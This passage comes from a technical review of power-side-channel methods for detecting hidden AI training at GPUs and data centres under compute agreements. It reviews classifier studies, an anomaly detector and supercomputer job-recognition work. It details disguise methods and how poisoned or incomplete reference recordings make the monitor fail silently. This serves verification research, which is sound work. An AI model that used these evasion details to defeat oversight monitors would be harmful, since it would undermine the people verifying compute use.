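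An idle GPU also produces a deep dip, so the test also requires more than half of the signal's power around the lowest point to be below 10 kilohertz. This holds during an update but not on an idle GPU, where high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kilohertz dominate. Gargiulo and Kulp added the test mainly to catch short LoRA updates hidden among inference, which the forests often missed because their features are averages over the whole five seconds.

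Every training trace in the study contained at least one complete update. Gargiulo and Kulp limited the number of batches per update in gradient accumulation to ensure this. The 96.6 per cent result therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise a stretch of training without an update. A training run with steps longer than five seconds would produce many such stretches, so a verifier would need longer windows to be sure that each contained an update.

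Rahman and Tajdari's classifier must depend on other differences, because readings taken once a second would rarely catch an update lasting 30 milliseconds. The two studies therefore support each other less directly than their similar scores suggest. Both distinguish training from inference, but they rely on different features, and an operator who removed those used in one study might leave those used in the other.

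### How much a slower recording loses

Gargiulo and Kulp first sampled some workloads at 100 million samples a second and found little signal above 1 megahertz, so they made the main recordings at 10 million. They then discarded more and more samples to see how far accuracy would fall. A digital recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so each reduction removed the highest remaining frequencies.

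| Samples a second | Highest frequency | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 4.9 MHz | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 305 kHz | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 153,000 | 76 kHz | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 38 kHz | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 19 kHz | 94.6% | 0.928 |

The last row uses one sample in 256. Its accuracy was two percentage points lower than at the full rate, or about 19 more wrong labels in 930 traces. The score was better at 38,000 samples a second than at 76,000, although the slower recording contains less information. Differences of two or three points between rows may therefore be due to chance.

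Kimpson found the same concentration at low frequencies in his own recordings from an H200. In bursts sampled 100 million times a second, 99.3 per cent of the variation in a training trace was below 20 kilohertz.

This is partly because the events that distinguish training last much longer than the 50-microsecond period of a 20-kilohertz signal. In the example above, a forward pass takes at least 66 milliseconds. If the model has 32 layers, each takes about two milliseconds, so the layers repeat at no more than 500 hertz. The update lasts tens of milliseconds, and a whole step lasts hundreds. Single operations within a layer are shorter, but a classifier doesn't need to detect them to recognise training.

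A verifier may therefore not need expensive recording equipment. The three-dollar sensor that Maia and colleagues used to infer network designs took 47,000 samples a second, which is above the lowest rate in the table. Nobody has tried such a sensor for telling training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tested no rate below 38,000 samples a second, so their results don't show how much lower the rate could go.

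### Does the backward pass give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect that training will always be detectable. A backward pass needs about twice as many operations as a forward pass, an approximation that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as many operations as reading it in inference. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that an operator can move this energy around but can't eliminate it.

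The argument concerns energy per token, whereas a power meter measures energy per second. Suppose a GPU performs 480 trillion operations a second and draws 600 watts, whether it is training a model with 8 billion weights or using it to read prompts. Reading a token takes 16 billion operations and training on it takes 48 billion, so the GPU can read 30,000 tokens a second or train on 10,000. Training uses 0.06 joules per token and reading uses 0.02, but the meter shows 600 watts in both cases. To tell the two apart, the verifier would also have to know how many tokens the GPU had processed.

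The factor of three also applies only to prefill. In decode for a single user, the same GPU must fetch 16 gigabytes of weights for every token. At the H200's full memory speed, this takes 3.3 milliseconds and, at 200 watts, about 0.67 joules, which is eleven times the energy used to train on a token in the example. Serving many users together spreads that energy over many tokens. Inference can therefore use more or less energy per token than training, depending on how the operator runs it.

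The measured power of training and inference also overlaps. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compares several makes of AI chip, *RPU* (2026) measures H100s serving a language model with 70 billion weights, and *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) measures A100s at a range of batch sizes. All three report inference power relative to the chip's rated maximum.

| Source | Hardware | Prefill | Decode |
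|---|---|---|---|
| *The xPU-athalon* | A100 and H100 | 75–100% | About 50–60% |
| *RPU* | Four H100s, 32 requests at a time | 90% | 34% |
| *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* | A100 | Up to about 100% | Up to about 95% with large batches |

Training doesn't necessarily draw more power than this. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of training on eight-H100 servers, where power peaked 18 per cent below the server's rating. Other kinds of inference can also run close to the limit, as *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found for the main phase of image generation.

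For independent support, Rahman and Tajdari cite POLCA, a 2023 study of Microsoft's data centres, which found that inference used less power than training. According to Vercellino and colleagues' summary, training left about 3 per cent of the available power unused at its peaks, and inference about 21 per cent. They attribute training's small margin to large synchronous peaks, and note that individual inference servers also had high peaks. The finding is therefore better evidence of how loads add up across many machines than of how to recognise training on one GPU.

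Knowing how much energy was used is also not enough to determine how much computing was done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

The energy argument does support a narrower claim, that there is a limit to how much training an operator can hide over weeks. To complete a given training run, the operator must use the energy its forward and backward passes require, and can only hide that use by spreading it out or mixing it with other work. Any particular 30-second window of training may still look like inference.

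### Training and prompt reading use memory alike

Power is a poor way to tell training from inference, partly because training and prefill load the chip in similar ways. Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory, shows how similar they are. Suppose a layer has d inputs and d outputs and processes n tokens. Its forward pass is one matrix multiplication, which takes 2nd² operations. If each number moves only once, the multiplication moves nd inputs, nd outputs and d² weights, or 2nd + d² numbers in total.

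The backward pass has two such multiplications, each with the same number of operations and the same table sizes as the one in the forward pass. Training therefore triples both the arithmetic and the data moved, so their ratio stays the same. With 4,096 tokens, 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and two bytes per number, the ratio is about 1,365 operations per byte in all three multiplications. That is well above the 206 at which an H200 becomes compute-bound.

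Rahman and Tajdari tested how often this overlap occurs by running 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and comparing their arithmetic intensity with the range they had measured for training. Of these, 101 (35 per cent) fell inside that range.

The overlap between training and inference depended on the workload. Image classifiers fell within the training range when they processed large batches, and vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, did so even with a single image. Prefill with GPT-2 models in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly. Decode had a much lower intensity because it was limited by memory.

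Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose difficult cases, and 115 of the 286 configurations were GPT-2 prefill, so the 35 per cent does not estimate how often real inference would resemble training. But the experiment rules out a simple detector that flags any job with a training-like intensity. They conclude that a detector has to use changes over time, and the second stage of their classifier ignores absolute power for the same reason. Their design therefore relies less on the energy argument than their discussion of it implies.

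### What the studies counted as inference

Gargiulo and Kulp used "inference" to mean forward passes over whole batches of text, as in prefill, with no tokens generated. They ran these passes in a continuous loop at the training batch size. This sensibly isolated the backward pass and the update, because everything else stayed the same. It also compared training with the phase of inference that most resembles it. But the classifier's data included no decode, no pauses between requests and no mixture of long and short prompts, all of which an ordinary AI service would produce.

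Kimpson filled part of this gap. He trained forests on Gargiulo and Kulp's undisguised recordings and applied them to his own recordings of a language model with 168 million weights. The forests labelled every window of undisguised training as training. They mislabelled 4 of 170 prefill windows as training and none of 850 decode windows, although they had no examples of decode to learn from.

The decode result is encouraging, but it shows only that the forests didn't misclassify decode as training. They may not have classified it as inference, since a decode window labelled as non-AI work would also count as correct. All the prefill windows came from a single run of one model.

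Two other versions of the classifier did far worse on prefill, flagging every window. One was the forests trained after Kimpson added Gargiulo and Kulp's disguised training to the training data. The other was trained on 300 new traces that he had recorded to Gargiulo and Kulp's design, and it used a different threshold. Similar classifiers can therefore give opposite results for the same permitted work, and a high score on one set of recordings isn't enough to predict which of them will raise false alarms on another.

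Rahman and Tajdari ran more varied inference workloads, covering image models, speech models and language models with up to 671 billion weights. But they list serving many users at once, which is how large AI services normally run, as one of the gaps in their data. Neither study therefore measured false alarms on the kind of inference that would probably make up most of the permitted work in a data centre.

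*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference will be harder to separate if their computations become more alike. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train reasoning models, already combines the two. The model first generates answers through ordinary prefill and decode, then learns from the results. Neither study names reinforcement learning among its undisguised training runs. Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, counts a five-second window as training only if it contains a complete training step, so a window from the answer-generating phase would not count, even though the training run requires that phase.

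## Do the results hold for models and machines that were not in the training data?

A fingerprinting classifier gives an unfamiliar kind of workload one of the labels from its training data, and a test that contains only familiar kinds can't reveal the mistake. Such a test relies on the closed-world assumption that every workload the classifier will be given belongs to a class in its training data. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026), a paper on identifying software from its outward behaviour, writes this assumption as I ⊆ M, where I is the set of programs to identify and M is the set of known reference models. It describes the assumption as often too strict.

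Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why network intrusion detectors that do well on known classes tend to disappoint in use. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples and much worse at noticing something new. Spam filters work because users keep supplying examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An intrusion detector has to catch attacks that nobody has seen before, in traffic so varied that harmless novelties are common. A verifier who monitors AI chips has both problems, because operators will run models and install chips that came out after the verifier trained the classifier.

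Classifiers usually give a confidence with each label, so rejecting low-confidence labels might catch models that were not in the training data. *FLINT* (2026) tested this on a classifier for federated learning, in which many devices train one network together and exchange updates by radio. The classifier recognised three families of network from the radio signals with a macro-F1 of 0.909. The confidence rule rejected only 11 per cent of signals from outside those families, and the other 89 per cent were labelled as a known family.

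### How researchers divide their recordings

A random split between training and test data can make a test much easier than it looks. Each of Rahman and Tajdari's windows shares half its readings with the window before it and the other half with the window after it. If someone put 80 per cent of such windows in the training data at random and tested on the rest, 96 per cent of the test windows would have at least one of these neighbours in the training data. For 64 per cent, both neighbours would be there, so the training data would include every reading in the window. A classifier could then score well by memorising individual runs.

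*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) reports that classifiers of brain recordings reached very high accuracy when the training and validation data came from the same people. The classifiers did no better than chance on people who were not in the training data.

Researchers can prevent this by keeping related windows on the same side of the split. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) does so for wearable sensors by grouping the data by person. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the right grouping depends on the claim. A test of personalised predictions can use other recordings of the same person, but a claim about new people requires testing on people who are not in the training data. In workload fingerprinting, the groups can be runs, workloads, models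 or machines.

Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows of a run together, so overlapping windows did not inflate their main result. But their 1,404 runs cover only about 150 different workloads, or about nine runs each. If nine runs are assigned to five groups at random, the chance that all nine end up in the same group is about 1 in 390,000. Nearly every test run must therefore have used a workload that was also in the training data. Rahman and Tajdari ran separate tests that left whole workloads or GPU models out of the training data, and Gargiulo and Kulp left out whole language models.

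| Left out of the training data | What the test measures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual runs | New runs of known workloads on known GPUs | 98.21% (Rahman and Tajdari, including disguised training) |
| A type of workload | New workloads on known GPUs | 97.6% on average (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| A language model | New models on the same GPU | 96.6% (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
| A GPU model | Known workloads on a new type of GPU | 99.8–100% (Rahman and Tajdari) |

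Neither study left both a workload and a GPU model out of the training data at the same time. A verifier would face that combination whenever an operator installed new chips to run a new model.

Even a careful split leaves fewer independent tests than windows. In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) examined classifiers that recognise human activities from wearable sensors. Overlapping each window with the next by 75 per cent produced nearly four times as many test windows as using no overlap, but less than twice as much information about accuracy. They also simulated pairs of equally good classifiers and compared them with a statistical test that treats every window as independent. The test should wrongly find a difference 5 per cent of the time, but it did so 72 per cent of the time when the question was which classifier would do better on new people.

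Similarly, Rahman and Tajdari's 26,496 windows come from only nine GPU models, and Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 traces come from one GPU. For a claim about new hardware, the sample sizes are therefore nine and one. Even if the nine GPU models were a random sample of all GPU models and the classifier worked on every one, it could still fail on up to 28 per cent of other GPU models, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

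### From one GPU to another

Rahman and Tajdari also trained classifiers on recordings from one GPU model and tested them on each of the others. Accuracy was consistently above 90 per cent when both were data-centre GPUs, but classifiers trained on a consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre GPUs.

Differences in scale may explain much of this failure. A decision tree compares each feature with fixed cut-off values. The laptop RTX 4050 has 6 gigabytes of memory and the B200 has 192, so a memory cut-off that separates two kinds of work on the laptop is of little use on the B200. The same applies to power cut-offs. Data-centre GPUs are more similar to each other in both memory and power.

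Training on several GPU models largely solved the problem of identifying workloads on a new one. Rahman and Tajdari trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, leaving out each GPU in turn. They report 100 per cent accuracy on eight of the nine. For the B200, their table gives 99.8 per cent but their text gives 99.4 per cent. These scores are higher than the 98.21 per cent for the whole collection, so they presumably cover only undisguised workloads.

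Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than examples from the monitored GPU. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 95.1 per cent accurate on the RTX 4050 when trained on that GPU alone, and 100 per cent accurate when trained on the other eight GPU models instead. They conclude that a regulator could train one classifier and use it everywhere, even on unfamiliar hardware, and that the poor results from single consumer GPUs don't matter for governance.

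It is reasonable to expect the results to hold for new NVIDIA chips that resemble existing ones. Most of the GPUs in the test had a similar GPU in the training data. The collection includes two versions of the A100, two of the H100, and the H200, which belongs to the same generation as the H100. The B200 was the only data-centre GPU of its generation, and it scored the lowest, though only slightly. Rahman and Tajdari did not test chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, which may not provide the same readings.

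The drop was much larger in the *InferNet* experiments, which used profiler output to identify a network's exact architecture. The two GPUs, a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000, belong to the same generation. A random forest trained on one identified only 43 to 45 per cent of the networks on the other. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that weighs each feature separately, identified 71 to 75 per cent. The test networks also had a different number of output classes from the training networks, but both methods still scored 100 per cent on the T4 after that change, so the difference in hardware must account for the drop.

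The perfect scores on one GPU did not predict that naive Bayes would transfer so much better than the other classifiers. That test was easy because repeated runs of the same network often produced identical profiles, and most of the classifiers needed only one training profile per architecture. The errors on the new GPU were often small, and naive Bayes still identified the right family 96 per cent of the time.

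Changing the software had a similar effect. A random forest trained on neural networks running in PyTorch identified 52 per cent of those running in TensorFlow, and one trained on TensorFlow identified 41 per cent of those in PyTorch. Accuracy fell because the two libraries use largely different kernels. Training on both raised it to 100 per cent. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) found the same pattern in attacks that identify which websites people visit through Tor, a system designed to hide this. Some attacks failed when the researchers trained them on traffic from one network and tested them on traffic from another, but recovered when the training data included both.

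Pooling works in these cases by adding the new condition to the training data, so it can't help with hardware or software that nobody has recorded yet, unless it resembles something already in that data.

### A detector that learns only the declared work

Kimpson's signature check, published in November 2026, learns only from recordings of the declared work, so no one has to anticipate every kind of training. An agreement could require operators to declare every workload, so that any other work would by definition depart from the declaration. This would reduce the difficulty that Sommer and Paxson described, because the permitted work would no longer include everything an operator might reasonably do.

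Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU in 62 runs, at about 200,000 samples a second. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. The recordings also included undisguised training, non-AI programs and five broad methods of hiding training: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, varying its timing, padding it and limiting its power.

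He tested the detector on one day's recordings and developed it on recordings from earlier days. He set the threshold using recordings from the day after the test day, but a real verifier would have to set it before monitoring began.

The detector is an isolation forest, a method that Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008. It measures how easily a window can be separated from the declared work:

1. Each of the 500 trees starts with a random sample of declared windows.
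2. The program picks one of the 25 features at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value of that feature.
3. It keeps cutting the resulting groups in the same way until each window is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
4. To score a new window, the program follows it down every tree and averages the number of cuts needed to isolate it, with an adjustment for branches that reached the maximum depth.

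A window that resembles many others takes many cuts to isolate, while an unusual one takes few. If h is the average number of cuts,

score = 2^(−h / c),

where c is the number of cuts expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for the software's default of 256 windows. A window that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only five scores 0.71. A higher score means the window is less like the declared work.

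To choose the threshold, Kimpson scored 340 windows from the day after the test, half of them decode and half idle. He set it at 0.629, the score that 5 per cent of these windows exceeded. That score corresponds to about seven cuts. The 5 per cent is the share of declared windows the verifier is willing to flag, and choosing it requires no examples of training.

### Detection and false alarms

The check flagged every window of side-by-side training and at least 99.9 per cent of windows from each of the other four methods and from undisguised training. Kimpson's rates exclude windows that contain only part of a training step.

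Kimpson then ran the check continuously on the test day's recordings, moving the window forward one second at a time. The recordings contained 192 bursts of training, each lasting between 5.1 and 240 seconds, hidden within declared inference. Four were cut off by the end of a recording. The check detected all the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the burst began. Kimpson counted these as detections because the check rarely flagged the gaps between bursts in the same recordings.

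The check detected all 188 bursts with every threshold and alarm rule Kimpson tried. The thresholds flagged between 1 and 10 per cent of the declared windows, and the rules differed in how many flagged windows triggered an alarm.

All 188 bursts came from the same model on the same GPU, and all alternated with inference rather than running side by side with it. The detector had no examples of side-by-side runs, but Kimpson measured their detection on recordings from the development days, so he could have seen those results while designing the detector.

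The check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. It spent only 0.475 hours on decode and none on prefill, so the low alarm rate applies mainly to an idle GPU.

The gap between declared and hidden work was also narrow. Declared windows scored 0.39 to 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored 0.66 to 0.71. In the side-by-side run closest to declared work, the lowest score was 0.658. Kimpson estimated that the threshold could rise as high as 0.641 with different calibration data, which would put it only 0.017 below that score.

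The scores are close together partly because an isolation forest makes all its cuts within the range of the declared recordings. A window far outside that range therefore scores about the same as one just beyond its edge, so the scores don't show what kind of undeclared work is running. The check even flagged every window of a run that computed weight updates but discarded them, leaving the model unchanged. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

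### Incomplete and contaminated recordings

The check depends on two sets of recordings, one to train the forest and one to set the threshold. Kimpson calls the two sets together the reference, and tested what happens when declared work is missing from one or both.

| Declared work used to train the forest | Declared work used to set the threshold | Side-by-side training flagged | Hidden bursts on the test day | Alarms on declared work |
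|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% | All 188 detected | 1 |
| Decode | Decode | 100% | 164 of 188 began during an alarm | Active for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0% | All 188 missed | None |

When both sets contained only decode, the detector flagged an idle GPU as suspicious almost all the time. This makes the detector useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong, so Kimpson calls it a loud failure. Similarly, when both sets left out prefill, the detector flagged every prefill window.

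The combination in the last row is more dangerous because it missed everything hidden on the test day and raised no alarms. A verifier who looked only at the alarms could not have distinguished it from a working monitor on a machine where nobody was training. The forest had no examples of idle time, so it gave idle windows high scores. Because half of the threshold recordings were idle, these scores raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of all the side-by-side training.

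The check can fail silently in the same way if the reference set includes recordings of training. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of the reference recordings exceed, so it rises sharply if about 5 per cent of them are of training. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 training windows to the 340 declared ones was enough to make the check miss the whole side-by-side run that most resembled declared work. If recordings of training get into the data used to fit the forest, the forest learns to treat training as declared work. When they made up 7 per cent of that data, the check no longer flagged ordinary full training, although it still flagged LoRA.

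Verifiers can test a monitor by running known training and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. This test would have exposed the monitor in the last row of the table, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of undisguised training windows, but not the one whose reference contained 18 training windows, which missed the hidden run yet still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training. The test training therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. Kimpson also recommends that the verifier watch the recording of the reference, so that the operator can't train during it. His own reference came from honest runs, and he added the training windows afterwards.

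### How long a reference lasts

Kimpson made five recordings on four days, and decode looked much the same in all of them. Only two were new data, because the other three were part of the reference. Idle time varied more. The check flagged 9 per cent of idle windows on the day used to set the threshold but 0.1 per cent the day before.

A reference from a single session worked poorly on other days. Kimpson built small references from ten windows each, spread over about four minutes of one decode recording. On average, they wrongly flagged 29 per cent of decode windows from other days. They also flagged 11 per cent of the remaining windows from their own recording, so the change of day accounts for at most 18 percentage points. These references were much smaller than the full one and used a different rule for flagging windows, so the 29 per cent is not an estimate of how a large reference from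 one day would perform. Still, the result suggests that a verifier should record declared work on several days.

A real AI service would need a much larger reference than Kimpson's, which covers three kinds of work on one small model. An operator might run many models, with prompts of different lengths and varying numbers of users, and the reference would have to include each kind of work. Kimpson did not test how the recording effort or the number of false alarms would grow. More varied declared work would also make the forest accept a wider range, and some hidden training might fall within it, especially since the margin was already narrow with one model.

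### Classifiers on another study's recordings

Kimpson trained two forests on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, one with their examples of disguised training and one without. The forests gave opposite results on permitted prefill, and their results also differed on Kimpson's own recordings of side-by-side training.

| Kimpson's windows | Forest without disguised examples: flagged as training | Forest with disguised examples: flagged as training |
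|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Side-by-side training, two runs | 100% | 100% |
| Side-by-side training, the run most like declared work | 0% | 100% |

Both forests recognised all the undisguised training, even though the optimizer update in Kimpson's small model takes an H200 roughly 0.6 milliseconds at full memory speed, compared with around 30 milliseconds for a model with ten billion weights. The forests must therefore have recognised training without a long dip in the current.

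Neither forest would have been suitable for monitoring this machine, because one missed an entire hidden run and the other flagged all the permitted prefill.

A summary score can hide such a failure. Before comparing the forests, Kimpson required each to flag at least 80 per cent of undisguised training and no more than 20 per cent of declared decode and prefill combined. The forest that flagged all prefill met this condition because only 170 of the 1,020 declared windows, or 16.7 per cent, were prefill. If half had been prefill, it would have flagged 50 per cent and failed.

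Different hardware probably doesn't explain these errors. Both studies used an H200 NVL hosted by Amodo Design, a company that rents out GPUs fitted with sensors, and the same type of current probe. The sampling rates and filters differed, which may have changed some features. But Kimpson also trained a classifier on 300 traces of his own, recorded to Gargiulo and Kulp's design. It had a macro-F1 of 0.933 on groups of those traces held out from training, but it also failed on his main recordings, where it flagged only 0.6 per cent of the hidden run that the first forest had missed and flagged every prefill window. Because the GPU and probe were the same, the difference must lie in the workloads or the recording session.

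A classifier did far better when its training data included the declared work on the monitored GPU. Kimpson trained one on examples of undisguised training, non-AI work and the declared work, but not of hidden training. It flagged all of the hidden run that the other two had missed. It also wrongly flagged 5.3 per cent of declared decode on the test day, compared with 0.6 per cent for the signature check. Adding examples of the other methods of hiding training reduced the false flags on decode to 1.5 per cent.

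Even that classifier depended on a very sensitive threshold. Nearly all the declared windows used for calibration scored exactly zero, so the threshold was set to zero too. Any window that the first stage recognised as AI work then counted as training if just one of the 500 trees in the second stage voted for training. A small change in the declared work could therefore produce many false flags.

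## Do the results carry over from one GPU to a data centre?

Most of the accuracies reported so far come from recordings of single GPUs. Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, and a verifier who doesn't trust the software inside a building may have only a meter on the building's supply cable. That meter measures the combined power of many machines and samples slowly, and equipment between it and the machines smooths the load. It loses most of the detail that a probe on one GPU records, but it can detect a repeating pattern that is barely visible on a single GPU.

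### What changes behind a shared meter

How much the total power of many machines varies depends on whether their fluctuations coincide. If 10,000 GPUs each vary by 100 watts and all rise and fall together, the total varies by 1 megawatt. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out and the total varies by about 100 × √10,000 watts, or 10 kilowatts.

GPUs that train one model together usually work in step, because none can continue until the slowest has finished and they have exchanged gradients. Their power therefore drops at the same moments. A single GPU has no such pauses for communication. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, its power draw was about 370 watts and changed by only a few watts during each training step. Inference servers, in contrast, handle requests that arrive at different times, so their brief power peaks during prefill rarely coincide.

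POLCA, a 2023 study of Microsoft's data centres, found this difference. Power in training clusters changed by up to 37.5 per cent of the provisioned capacity (the power set aside for the machines) within two seconds, compared with up to 9 per cent for inference. At a site provisioned for 100 megawatts, those changes would be up to 37.5 megawatts for training and 9 for inference. Inference power also followed a daily cycle of demand but stayed fairly steady over a few seconds. The study aimed to fit more servers into a fixed power budget and did not build a detector.

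A meter outside the server also records the power drawn by parts other than the GPUs. Latif and colleagues measured the power draw of servers with eight H100s training an image classifier and a language model with 13 billion weights. According to Vercellino and colleagues, power peaked at 8.4 kilowatts. The eight GPUs are rated at 5.6 kilowatts together, so roughly a third of that peak came from processors, fans and other components. Larger training batches also changed the power draw considerably.

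Like power supplies, cooling obscures the signal before it reaches the meter, because it adds a slowly varying load. Operators obscure it further by deliberately limiting large power swings. *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes power capping, which restricts how much power a chip may draw, as an effective way to do this during language-model training.

The clue that worked best on a single H200 was the brief dip in power during the optimizer update. A meter that takes ten samples a second is too slow to capture that dip, so a detector at the building's electricity supply has to rely on the rhythm of whole training steps.

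### Recognising jobs on supercomputers

Supercomputer operators began trying to recognise jobs from their power draw well before anyone proposed it for AI agreements. They mainly wanted to save energy and catch misuse. An early study, *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads* (Granados, Probst and colleagues), divided 388 power traces from 21 benchmarks (standard test programs) into phases and matched each phase to a known program.

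Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, used one meter for a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They did the work between 2015 and 2017, on ordinary processors without GPUs. They were concerned about people who use public supercomputers for private gain, such as some researchers who mined bitcoin in 2014 on a machine owned by the US National Science Foundation.

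The meter recorded the rack's current 120 times a second, and a random forest labelled the recording in eight-second windows. When only one program was running, the forest identified three large scientific programs without error. It did much worse on programs that drew a nearly constant current, with a recall of 3 per cent for one of them. Precision was 17 per cent for a short sorting program, because the forest gave that program's label to windows from most of the other programs.

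To imitate a busy rack, Copos and Peisert added recordings of up to ten other programs to the target program's recording. They argue that this is equivalent to running the programs together, because each computer in the rack runs only one job and the currents add up. With ten others added, they could still identify one demanding program with precision and recall of about 93 per cent. Lighter programs became hard to find, and false alarms increased more than missed cases. A shared meter is therefore better for finding one very large job than for finding a small job among many.

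In 2021, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues adapted the method to a single IBM server, measuring its power at the wall socket (*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*). They note that jobs sharing a machine interfere with each other, so their combined power need not equal the sum of separate recordings. Their classifier told six benchmarks apart with a macro-F1 of 0.98. This fell to 0.85 in a second experiment, which used different versions of the same benchmarks and varied the number of parallel processes. The score improved when they gave each number of processes its own label, so a program's power signature evidently changes when it is spread over more of the machine. A verifier would face a similar problem with training runs of different sizes.

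Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, studied more than 60,000 jobs that ran in 2021 on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The jobs had no labels describing their power behaviour, so the team reduced each job's power curve to 186 features, compressed these to ten numbers and grouped similar jobs together. They then trained a classifier to assign each finished job to one of these groups or mark it as unknown.

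The "unknown" label lets the classifier set aside work unlike anything in its training data. But the groups are based on how jobs use power, and different programs can use it in the same way, so a verifier couldn't tell whether a job was training a network even if it was put in the right group. The method also depends on the operator's records. Karimi and colleagues used the supercomputer's scheduling logs to find which computers each job had used, then averaged those computers' power. *Minos* (2026) also groups GPU programs by power behaviour, using how often and how far their power rises above the chip's rated limit.

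In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published labelled recordings from a cluster whose GPU section has 224 computers with two V100 GPUs each. The team ran 3,430 jobs with 26 neural networks and logged seven readings from each GPU, including power, temperature and memory use, about nine times a second.

The best classifier, a random forest, identified the network with 93.0 per cent accuracy from one minute of readings taken from the middle of each recording. The most common network accounted for only about 7 per cent of the jobs. With the first minute instead, the best accuracy was 83.2 per cent, possibly because jobs begin by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every network.

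All 3,430 jobs were training jobs, so the classifier was tested only on identifying which network was being trained, not on telling training apart from other workloads. Many jobs used several GPUs, and the data contain about five recordings per job on average. Tang and colleagues put 80 per cent of the recordings in the training set but don't mention keeping recordings of the same job together. If recordings of one job were split between the training and test sets, the classifier could have identified some test recordings because they resembled training recordings from other GPUs in that job.

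| Study | Where the power was measured | Recordings | Possible answers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | Supply of a 36-computer rack | 50 per program | 10 programs | No errors on three programs, each running alone |
| Köhler and colleagues | Supply of one server | 6 per benchmark | 6 benchmarks | Macro-F1 of 0.98 |
| Karimi and colleagues | Each computer in a supercomputer | More than 60,000 jobs | Groups of similar power curves, or unknown | No labels to check the groups against |
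| Tang and colleagues | Each GPU in a cluster | 3,430 jobs | 26 networks | 93.0% accuracy |

### Traffic between machines

Training on several machines also produces network traffic. The machines exchange a gradient for every weight, so the amount and timing of the traffic depend on the model. Dai, Guo and Wang (2024), in *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, combined these traffic patterns with software power readings to infer a model's settings during training, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. They report that the attack still worked while other programs made heavy use of the memory and the network.

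The attack was designed to copy a model that is already known to be in training, so its accuracy doesn't show how well one could tell training from inference using traffic. A verifier would also need access to the network inside the building. Kimpson and colleagues count network taps among the methods that require trusting hardware the operator controls, which is why they studied an external power meter.

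### A simulated data centre

In an October 2026 study, Kimpson and colleagues asked whether a single meter could reveal a large training run at a site that had declared it was running inference. They had no power recordings from such a site, so they simulated all the data-centre traces in the study.

One large job accounts for 90 per cent of the peak power of the simulated AI work. Four small training runs share 5 per cent, and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt already trained models, share the other 5 per cent. The large job is inference at an honest site and training at a dishonest one. Both sites run the same kinds of smaller jobs, so finding a trace of training isn't enough to identify a dishonest site.

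Each step of the large training run takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. The GPUs compute for 55 to 80 per cent of that time, and then power falls by about 30 per cent while they communicate. This regular cycle appears as a narrow peak, called a spectral line, when the signal is broken down by frequency. A step of 1.25 seconds, for example, produces a line at 0.8 hertz. The simulation lets the line drift in frequency, because overheated GPUs and congested network links can slow real training for seconds to hours.

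Simulated inference has no such line. It consists of a constant load, irregular variation from decode and short pulses from prefill at random times. The simulation makes the irregular variation strong, partly by treating all the inference as one large service. In a real data centre, the variations from many independent servers would partly cancel out.

The meter's own averaging affects how much of the cycle it records. If each reading is the average power over the previous τ seconds, the share of a regular variation at frequency f that remains is

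|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

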